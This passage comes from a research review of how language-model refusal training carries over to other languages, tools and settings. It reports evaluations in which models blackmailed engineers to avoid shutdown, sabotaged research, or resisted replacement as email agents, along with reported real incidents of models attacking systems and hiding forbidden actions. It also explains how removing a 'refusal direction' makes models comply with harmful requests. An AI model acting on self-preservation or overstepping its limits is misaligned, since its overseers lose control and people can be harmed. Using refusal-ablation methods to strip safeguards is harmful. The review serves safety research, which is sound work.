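The next table compares the language experiments by the share of failures that training removed in languages outside the new training data.

| Experiment | Refusal at the start | New training languages | Harmful help in held-out languages | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 8B | Removed | English | 58.0 → 2.7 | 95% |
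| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 70B | Removed | English | 66.7 → 5.6 | 92% |
| Miao and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Intact | All but the one tested | 10.1 → 3.9 | 62% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model*, Apertus-8B | Intact | 44 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 79% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama-3.1-8B | Intact | 44 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 87% |

The starting models probably explain much of the difference. A model whose refusal has been removed fails on easy requests as well as hard ones, so the improvement measured after the new training includes fixing both. An intact model already refuses the easy requests, so its remaining failures are ones its earlier training couldn't prevent. Removing 95 percent of failures in the first kind of model is therefore not a better result than removing 62 percent in the second.

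A model without its refusal direction may also still recognize harm in many languages, in which case English examples would only have to restore the link between recognizing harm and refusing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained 8B model did better in some languages than the original Llama had. The original gave harmful help on 33.7 percent of Slovenian requests, while the version retrained on English did so on 2.1 percent. The test may have favored the retrained model, because the same process generated both the training requests and the test requests.

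The effect of model size is harder to judge. After English-only training, the 70B model failed on low-resource languages almost three times as often as the 8B model (9.1 percent against 3.3). This could mean that larger models keep their languages more separate, but the two models also differed in which language they replied in. The 70B model nearly always used the language of the question, while the share of such replies from the 8B model fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the 8B model was giving the English refusals it had just learned, its lower failure rate came partly from answering users in the wrong language.

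The choice of test can matter more than any of this. Miao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, before any new training, gave harmful help with 34.9 percent of MultiJail requests, while *How I Aligned Your Model* reports 3.3 percent. The two averages cover different languages, but the gap is also large in English alone, where the figures are 14.6 and 1.6 percent for the same 315 requests. The experiments used different judges, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and perhaps different settings for generating the answers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues' results also suggest that some of these requests are harmless, so some of the "failures" left after training may be answers a model should give.

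## Training on reasons and on varied settings

A developer who adds refusal examples form by form will always miss some forms. Two proposals would make those gaps matter less. One is to teach a model why it should decline a request, so that it can apply the same reasons to new forms of the request. The other is to vary the settings of the training examples so much that the model can't tie refusal to any one setting. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested both at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

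Their work began with a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional company scenarios, these models sometimes did harm that no user had asked for, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Since this differs from complying with a harmful request, the results are only indirect evidence about refusal. They help show whether safety training in one setting changes behavior in another.

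### The gap in Claude 4's training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. The first is that the safety training rewarded it by mistake, and the second is that the training in coding and other skills taught it. The third is that the safety training had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about machines that turn on their makers. They think the gap is the main cause, because Claude 4's safety training was nearly all chat, while in the scenarios the model worked alone and had tools.

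In their experiments, misconduct fell when they improved the safety examples, and also when they gave the model more text about well-behaved AIs. Misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model with neither improvement, whereas it should have risen if reinforcement learning were the cause. But these runs used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so they are fair evidence against the first explanation and weak evidence against the second.

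In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Only the name changed between the versions. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had attached good behavior to the character of Claude, and that the model acted differently when it played someone else.

### Tools that serve no purpose

To test the effect of variety, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of one early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on different mixes of exercises. In the simple exercises, the user's message contained a harmful request, and the system prompt was short or absent. The augmented exercises kept the same user messages but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a human user.

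Misconduct in the agent scenarios fell faster when the mix included augmented exercises, but how much this helped is unclear. The post calls the improvement "small but significant" in describing the experiment, but its introduction says the training reduced misconduct substantially. The post plots the results as curves in a chart and gives no percentages in the text.

The experiment also added both tool definitions and new system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping would be acceptable. With those prompts, the model had to refuse despite an argument for helping, which is harder than refusing the same request next to an unused tool definition. That difference may account for most of the effect. A run that added only the tool definitions would separate the effects of the two changes.

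The comparison also omits the most direct test, which is whether the model became better at refusing harmful requests when tools are visible. The augmented exercises trained it to do this, but the published curves measure misconduct instead. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found weaker refusal in eight models when tools were visible.

### Examples with and without reasons

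To test the effect of training on reasons, Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude write scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. Then they generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training the model on the improved answers, which more often discussed the ethics of the situation.

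A third dataset contained no scenarios of this kind. Instead, users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
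| None | none | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the tests, answers with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3 |
| More scenarios and answers of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that reasons matter. The AI declines to do wrong in every transcript of both datasets, yet training on the answers with reasons eliminated far more of the misconduct. The pattern was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain it. The answers might still differ in other ways. For example, an AI that openly objects to a plan behaves better than one that merely ignores a chance to cheat, even if neither gives a reason.

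The advice data worked about as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. Most of the benefit came from how the researchers produced the answers rather than from the unfamiliar setting. In a last step, they gave Claude the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and had it rewrite each answer. Without that step, misconduct was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2 percent, a change within the margin of error.

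Training on scenarios close to the tests lowered misconduct in the three tests but not in a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of that audit. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same form of input faces the same risk, because the test may no longer reveal failures elsewhere.

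None of these tests contains a harmful request from a user, so they can't show whether a model that has learned reasons would refuse one written in Welsh or shown in a photograph.

### Explaining the rules before giving examples

The same refusal examples can fit a broad rule, "decline harmful requests", and a narrow one, "decline harmful requests in short English messages". For an ideal learner that weighs the rules by Bayes' theorem after seeing the training data *D*,

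$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{broad})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

If all the examples are short English messages, both rules predict them equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the outcome depends entirely on which rule the learner favored beforehand. Developers can add examples in other forms, which count against the narrow rule, or try to change which rule the model favors before it sees any examples. Neural networks are not ideal learners, so the formula only illustrates the choice.

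Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons for its rules.

In the simplest demonstration, what a model had read beforehand determined how it generalized from the same training examples. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B read documents that explained certain preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another read documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. Both then trained on identical chats that favored, for instance, cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics.

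Li and colleagues wrote a spec on self-preservation, trained two models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, but with written reasoning about the rules in the fine-tuning examples, the rates were 48 and 14 percent respectively.

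The spec covered the same temptations that the test presents, so only the setting was new. This overlap matters less for the question of form, because developers usually know that they want a model to decline requests for help with fraud but can't foresee how such a request will arrive. The result shows that what a model learns from short chats can carry over to long tasks with tools, though again for misconduct and not for refusal.

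More fine-tuning examples can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the largest amounts, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct without any documents, provided the examples included written reasoning. They ran this comparison only once for each number of examples. The result suggests that the documents mainly reduce how many examples are needed, at least on a test this easy.

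They also compared reasons with longer lists of rules, and a developer faces a similar choice when deciding how to cover input forms. Three specs shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added explanations, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions lowered misconduct, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this behavior fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and 12 percent with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent to 0 percent with explanations and 2 percent with subrules. The subrules listed kinds of conduct, so the comparison might turn out differently for a list of languages or file types.

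### When stories about good AIs did not help

In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmlessness and so was unlikely to undo it.

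OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses to behave well, and another on the same number in which an AI chooses to behave badly. They then gave both copies, and a third that had skipped this stage, the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

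On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic chat tests, the model trained on good behavior and the one trained on bad behavior mostly scored about the same, and on one broad test the model trained on bad behavior did better. The three models' average scores on the tests with agents did not differ significantly.

The contrast with Li and colleagues is more likely due to the stage after training on documents than to the amount of text or a lack of reasons. OpenAI used more text, about 340 million tokens compared with 41 million, and its documents described why the AI avoided the alternative. But OpenAI left out safety training on purpose, to isolate the documents' effect, while Li and colleagues found that documents without demonstrations did far less than the two together. Reading about good behavior may help a model extend safety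 examples to new settings without being a substitute for those examples.

### Reasoning about the policy and judging the answer

OpenAI had already tried to teach models to reason about rules in 2024 with deliberative alignment, which it used to train o1 and o3 for safety. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

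Of the methods in this section, deliberative alignment has been tested most directly on refusing requests in new forms, because the original work tried it on encodings and languages absent from the safety training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, summarize the outcome as better generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. One would hope for this result if the model works out what a request means before consulting the policy, since the policy is the same in every language.

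Newer results show that deliberative alignment has limits. The o3 model was trained with it but still responded differently to the two wordings of the pyrotechnics request, and its reasoning turned to the weapons policy only when the request sounded malicious. The weaker baseline in the tests by Li and colleagues was also based on deliberative alignment, but it used only the demonstration stage, and the tests measured misconduct, so they provide little evidence about refusal under the full method.

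OpenAI's next step was safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, which keeps the reasoning about policy but rewards safe, helpful answers instead of correct refusals. Judging the answer may help with differences in surface form, because dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether the question came in English or Javanese. The grader should therefore give the same score in both cases, provided it can read both languages.

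But a consistent grader doesn't make up for requests missing from training. If no Javanese request appears in training, the model never receives a score for a Javanese answer, and after training there is no grader to correct it. Yuan and colleagues describe graders that receive only the prompt and the final response. If such a grader were the only check on a model with tools, the model could make a harmful tool call, decline the request in its final response, and still earn a high reward.

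Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they received safe-completion or refusal training, then tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model's answers were safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other model's when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Human reviewers, who judged answers to a separate sample of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the other model's in 30 percent.

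The gain on unclear requests suggests that the model relied less on whether a request sounded malicious, though the test did not compare different wordings of the same request. Real users write in many languages and formats, but the results are broken down only by intent and type of harm, so a weakness in one language or format might not show in the averages.

### Rewards for good conduct in one field

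Jagadeesh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied how far the effects of reward training spread when it covers only part of what a model does. They replaced 5 percent of the usual training data with difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as law, education and engineering. They rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

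The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 outside tests. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were significant. In a stricter version, where the new conversations were all about health and the tests were not, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its honesty score rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

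Varied settings were not enough by themselves. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same varied conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of good conduct. That model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good conduct improved on seven. A wide range of subjects may not have been necessary either, since training on health alone also worked.

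Part of the effect was that the model refused more often. With the new data, the refusal rate rose by about four-fifths, from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the safety and conduct tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain the whole effect, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused.

One of the 53 tests, AgentHarm, comes close to testing a new form of harmful request, because the new data did not specifically reward good behavior in tool use. AgentHarm is the set of harmful agent tasks that Hadeliya and colleagues padded. The model improved on it, but its scores were near the maximum from the start, so the test could show little transfer.

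### How far the tests were from the training

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about the field. Writing for an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This assessment deserves weight because it came almost seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, and after incidents in which newer Claude models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. However, it is a general assessment and isn't specifically about refusal.

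The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a method can generalize from chat to three fictional scenarios and still fail in some of the far more varied work that agents now do. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples close to the tests did not generalize, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. They also ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scale.

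Situations can be new to different degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay that argues for wider training data, uses the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. Photographs from new angles within the range covered in training are hardly new. A different fork of a similar design is slightly new. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a serious test. Testing in Galician after training in Portuguese is like testing on the fork of similar design, while moving from advising users to working alone with tools is closer to testing on the wooden fork.

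By that standard, several of these methods have passed harder tests than most of the fine-tuning experiments that added languages, but only deliberative alignment was clearly tested on whether a model refuses requests in forms left out of its safety training. Those forms were encodings and languages. For the other methods, the evidence on tools is mainly about how an agent itself behaves, and the comparisons did not separate typed requests from images or speech.

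A fairly inexpensive experiment could fill the gap. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same harmful requests in short English messages, using bare refusals for one copy and refusals that explain the harm for the other. They could then test both copies on harmful and harmless requests in held-out languages, in images and with tools. Explanations would be most likely to help where a model can interpret a request correctly but complies anyway. In a language the model processes poorly, it may fail to identify a request for help with fraud even if it can explain why fraud is wrong.

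## What happens inside the model when refusal fails to transfer

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but helps with it in Swahili may not recognize the harm in Swahili, or it may recognize the harm and still not refuse. These failures need different remedies. If the model doesn't recognize the harm, it has to understand the language better, and extra refusal examples may only teach it to refuse Swahili in general. Training only has to strengthen the link from recognition to refusal if the model already recognizes the harm. Researchers try to tell the two failures apart by measuring the model's internal activity, because the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

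### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Like Gupta and colleagues, researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Each average is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that harmful requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The score of a request at point *x* is its position along that direction:

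$$s(x)=x\cdot\hat r,\qquad \hat r=(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

A harmful request at (6, 3) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. A harmless one at (3, −1) scores 1. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4.

So far the score only goes along with refusal. To test whether it also causes refusal, researchers change it and watch what the model does. They can remove the direction from a harmful request or add it to a harmless one:

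$$x_{\text{removed}}=x-(x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,\qquad x_{\text{added}}=x+r$$

Removing the direction moves the harmful request from (6, 3) to (2.4, −1.8), where it scores 0 and the model answers it. Adding the direction moves the harmless request from (3, −1) to (6, 3), where it scores 6 and the model refuses it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

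In the toy model, a harmful request in another language might score only 2.8, which is below the threshold, so the model would answer it. If harmless requests in that language score around −1, the two kinds are still easy to distinguish by score. If harmless requests also score around 2.8, the score no longer distinguishes them from harmful ones.

A model may also represent a request's harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activity at the end of the user's instruction with its activity at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled its activity for other accepted requests.

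Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the models' internal activity along a direction computed at the end of the instruction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though that push makes models refuse. Registering harm and refusing can therefore each occur without the other.

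Most studies of languages and tools don't carefully separate harmfulness from refusal. They use the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, usually measured at the end of the prompt. The name for this difference varies between studies, with some using "refusal direction" and others "harmfulness direction".

### One direction across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. When they removed the refusal direction derived from English, models from four families complied with harmful requests far more often in every language. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai instead brought compliance close to or above 90 percent in nearly every language, in each of three models. These languages evidently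 share much of the mechanism that produces refusal.

Failures in other languages then need another explanation, and Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from requests of the same kind and *b* its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is the average of

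$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table lists it next to the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Llama-3.1-8B, complied | Gemma-2-9B, separation | Gemma-2-9B, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
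| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

Separation between harmful and harmless requests is best in English, as it should be if weak recognition explains the failures, but it predicts refusal poorly in the other languages. By this measure, Llama separates the requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests that lie close together without being far from the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the score can't establish weak recognition as the cause.

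Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Language | Unaltered model | English direction removed | English direction added | Separation |
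|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | not given | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 | 0.07 |

As in the earlier results, removing the English direction eliminated most of the refusals that remained in each language, and separation was weaker outside English. This time, separation also matched refusal rates fairly well, since the model refused least in the two languages where it separated the requests worst.

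The results differ for directions computed from languages in which the model rarely refuses. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6 percent. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance from 24.7 to 71.9 percent in Belarusian and from 4.9 to 33.2 percent in English. The method may partly explain the weak effects. Wang and colleagues, whose procedure Ivanova followed, computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse, and there can't have been many of those in Tajik.

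Adding the English direction made the model refuse more than half of the harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. This shows that the model can refuse in those languages, but not that it recognizes the harm, because adding such a direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. Some of the 92 percent in Tajik may also be confused answers. Even in Belarusian, where the model failed to refuse about 24 percent of requests, it gave harmful answers to only 16 percent.

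### Harm that registers without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, is the clearest attempt to determine which of the two failures occurs. They extended the same collection of requests to 23 languages and grouped the languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages each had more than 1 percent of the text, seven had between 0.1 and 1 percent, and six had less than 0.1 percent. On average, the three models tested refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the top tier, 78.9 percent in the middle tier and 43.9 percent in the bottom tier. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

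| Model | Harmful, top tier | Harmful, middle tier | Harmful, bottom tier | Harmless, top tier | Harmless, bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from the ten top-tier languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one. It was above 0.85 for most combinations of model and language, including several where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower on average in the bottom tier than in the top tier. Adding the direction restored many refusals in the bottom tier, though it had to be added more strongly than in the top tier. These results are consistent with a model that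 represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

Recognition can still be poor at an AUC of 0.85. The next table uses invented scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model that refuses any input scoring above 2.

| Case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 98 | 2 | 0.998 |
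| All scores shift down | −2 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Only harmful scores shift down | 0 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.92 |

Refusal falls by the same amount in the last two cases, but a lower threshold would fully repair the damage only if all scores shift down. When only the harmful requests' scores shift down, they overlap more with the harmless ones, and no threshold can fully separate the two, even though the AUC is still 0.92. At an AUC of 0.85, the best threshold would misjudge about 23 percent of harmful requests and 23 percent of harmless ones.

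The real models also refused more harmless requests in the bottom tier than in the top one, which neither kind of shift predicts. Some real loss of separation could explain this, or the judge may have mistaken confused answers for refusals. A check of 600 answers found that the judge made that kind of mistake more often than the reverse. The paper's title therefore goes further than its evidence. In the text, Aziz and colleagues claim more cautiously that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and their measurements support that.

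They also tested whether the existing signal was good enough to act on. They trained a small classifier on the models' activity in the top-tier languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. While the model was answering, the system added the direction if the classifier labeled the request harmful and removed it otherwise, without changing the model's parameters.

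In the six bottom-tier languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. The model must have retained some information about which requests were harmful, because it could not have improved so selectively without it.

About a third of the harmful requests still got an answer, and the reasons varied by model. For Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94 percent of these answered requests harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly labeled 68 percent of them harmful, but the model answered even with the direction added. This happened with more than half of all harmful Amharic requests to Qwen. The amount added may have been too small, or refusal in Amharic may depend on something that this direction doesn't capture. Either way, a better threshold alone would not help with those requests.

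### A higher threshold with tools

Tools seem to change what it takes to trigger a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, used the harmful agent tasks in AgentHarm to separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused in three of its conditions.

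| Model | Chat without tools | Tools visible, prose answer requested | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 81 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 72 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 64 | 45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95 | 86 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 89 | 79 |

Showing the tools alone produced 23 to 62 percent of the full drop, depending on the model. When the system prompt still told the model to issue tool calls but the user's message asked for prose, the share was 35 to 88 percent. A system prompt describing the model as an agent had little effect without any tools.

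The models still represented the harm internally. A direction computed from chat requests separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. Rodríguez and colleagues then compared chat and tool requests with similar harm scores. The models refused nearly all harmful chat requests regardless of score, but they mostly answered low-scoring harmful tool requests and refused only above a fairly sharp threshold. In the lowest-scoring third of requests, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

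This is good evidence that tools change how perceived harm leads to refusal, but it doesn't show that the chat threshold was right. According to the paper's breakdown, the models also refused between 23 and 61 percent of the benchmark's harmless requests in chat, not counting answers that only cited a lack of tools. Some of the drop may therefore be a welcome fall in over-refusal, since a request to carry out a task makes more sense when the model has the tools for it. The size of this effect depends on how often the models refuse harmless requests once they have tools. The scoring also differs between the conditions, because a judge reads the chat answers while a program checks for the harmful tool call when the models have tools.

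Chat and tools also seem to share less of the underlying mechanism than languages do. The similarity between the chat and tool directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off neurons in seven of the eight models. The harm signal in each setting weakened more when they switched off the neurons that contributed most to it in that setting than when they switched off those that contributed most in the other setting. The method was hard to apply to the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, because it routes each token through different parts of the network.

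### Why a good predictor may be a poor control

A score can predict refusal without being its main cause. When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal in tool requests to its level in chat, only some of the unsafe calls disappeared. Nawal and colleagues shifted the activity of seven models along a refusal direction computed from text, just before each model decided whether to fetch a web page. This changed the rate of tool calls in four of the models, but the size and direction of the change varied.

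The score may also reflect something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on models' internal activity relied on trigger words and how instructions were phrased, and that simple counts of word sequences worked about as well. The multilingual studies may have this problem because they take their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm. For instance, a direction that detects the topic of crime could separate them in Khmer, but it would also give a high score to a question about preventing burglary. Harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones would make a stricter test. AgentHarm's harmless tasks come closer to this, which may be one reason the AUC was lower in some of the tool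 tests.

Most of these measurements come from just before the model starts to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes registered the harm in a disguised request only while writing the harmful answer. A low score at the end of the prompt may therefore mean late recognition rather than no recognition.

The evidence about languages comes mostly from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in the tool study has 70 billion. Outside researchers can't measure or alter the internal activity of the leading commercial models in this way. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. This matters because *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that reasoning models carry the refusal signal partly in their written reasoning, so a single direction captures less of it.

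### How many examples a new form needs

If a model already represents the harm in a new form, a few examples may be enough to reset the threshold. In the low-resource experiment, one or two examples of each kind from the target language often noticeably improved the classifier, and some models needed none. With only top-tier data, the intervention widened the gap between refusal of harmful and harmless requests from 15 to 39 percentage points in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma. In Llama, the gap narrowed from 27 to 19 points with that data and widened, to 42, only with the 64 target-language examples. These examples adjusted a classifier outside the model, so refusal training might need more of them for the same effect.

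The examples may not need to come from every language either. Aziz and colleagues added examples from one bottom-tier language to the classifier's training and tested it on another. Gemma's classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.91 on both the added language and the others. Qwen's score fell from 0.84 on the added language to 0.79 on the others, and Llama's fell from 0.80 to 0.63. As in the fine-tuning experiments, relatedness between languages did not explain which pairs worked. A developer could therefore take examples from a few low-resource languages, but would have to test the others to know whether they are covered.

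Another option is to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal directly. Miao and colleagues' fine-tuning of the parameters that support refusal across languages is one version of this. HARC is another. It trains a model so that harmful requests produce both a strong harm signal and a strong refusal signal, before and during the answer, and harmless requests produce neither. With *p* for the strength of each signal and *m* for a target level, the loss for a harmful request includes

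$$\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{refusal}})$$

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak to about 21 percent of its original level, without raising over-refusal. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, which probably account for some of the gain. Because the formula adds two separate terms, it rewards each signal on the training requests without requiring one to lead to the other. Testing the trained models in Amharic or with tools would show whether the link holds in forms the training left out.

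Adding refusal examples in a language would help little if the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests in that language, as seems to be the case for Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir. The examples would mostly teach the model to refuse more of everything, and it probably needs more ordinary text in the language first. With tools, refusal weakened most for the requests with the lowest harm scores, so adding more blatantly harmful examples would do little. The training data would instead need borderline tasks with the tools available, including harmless ones that the model should carry out.

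## Mathematical theories of what training must cover

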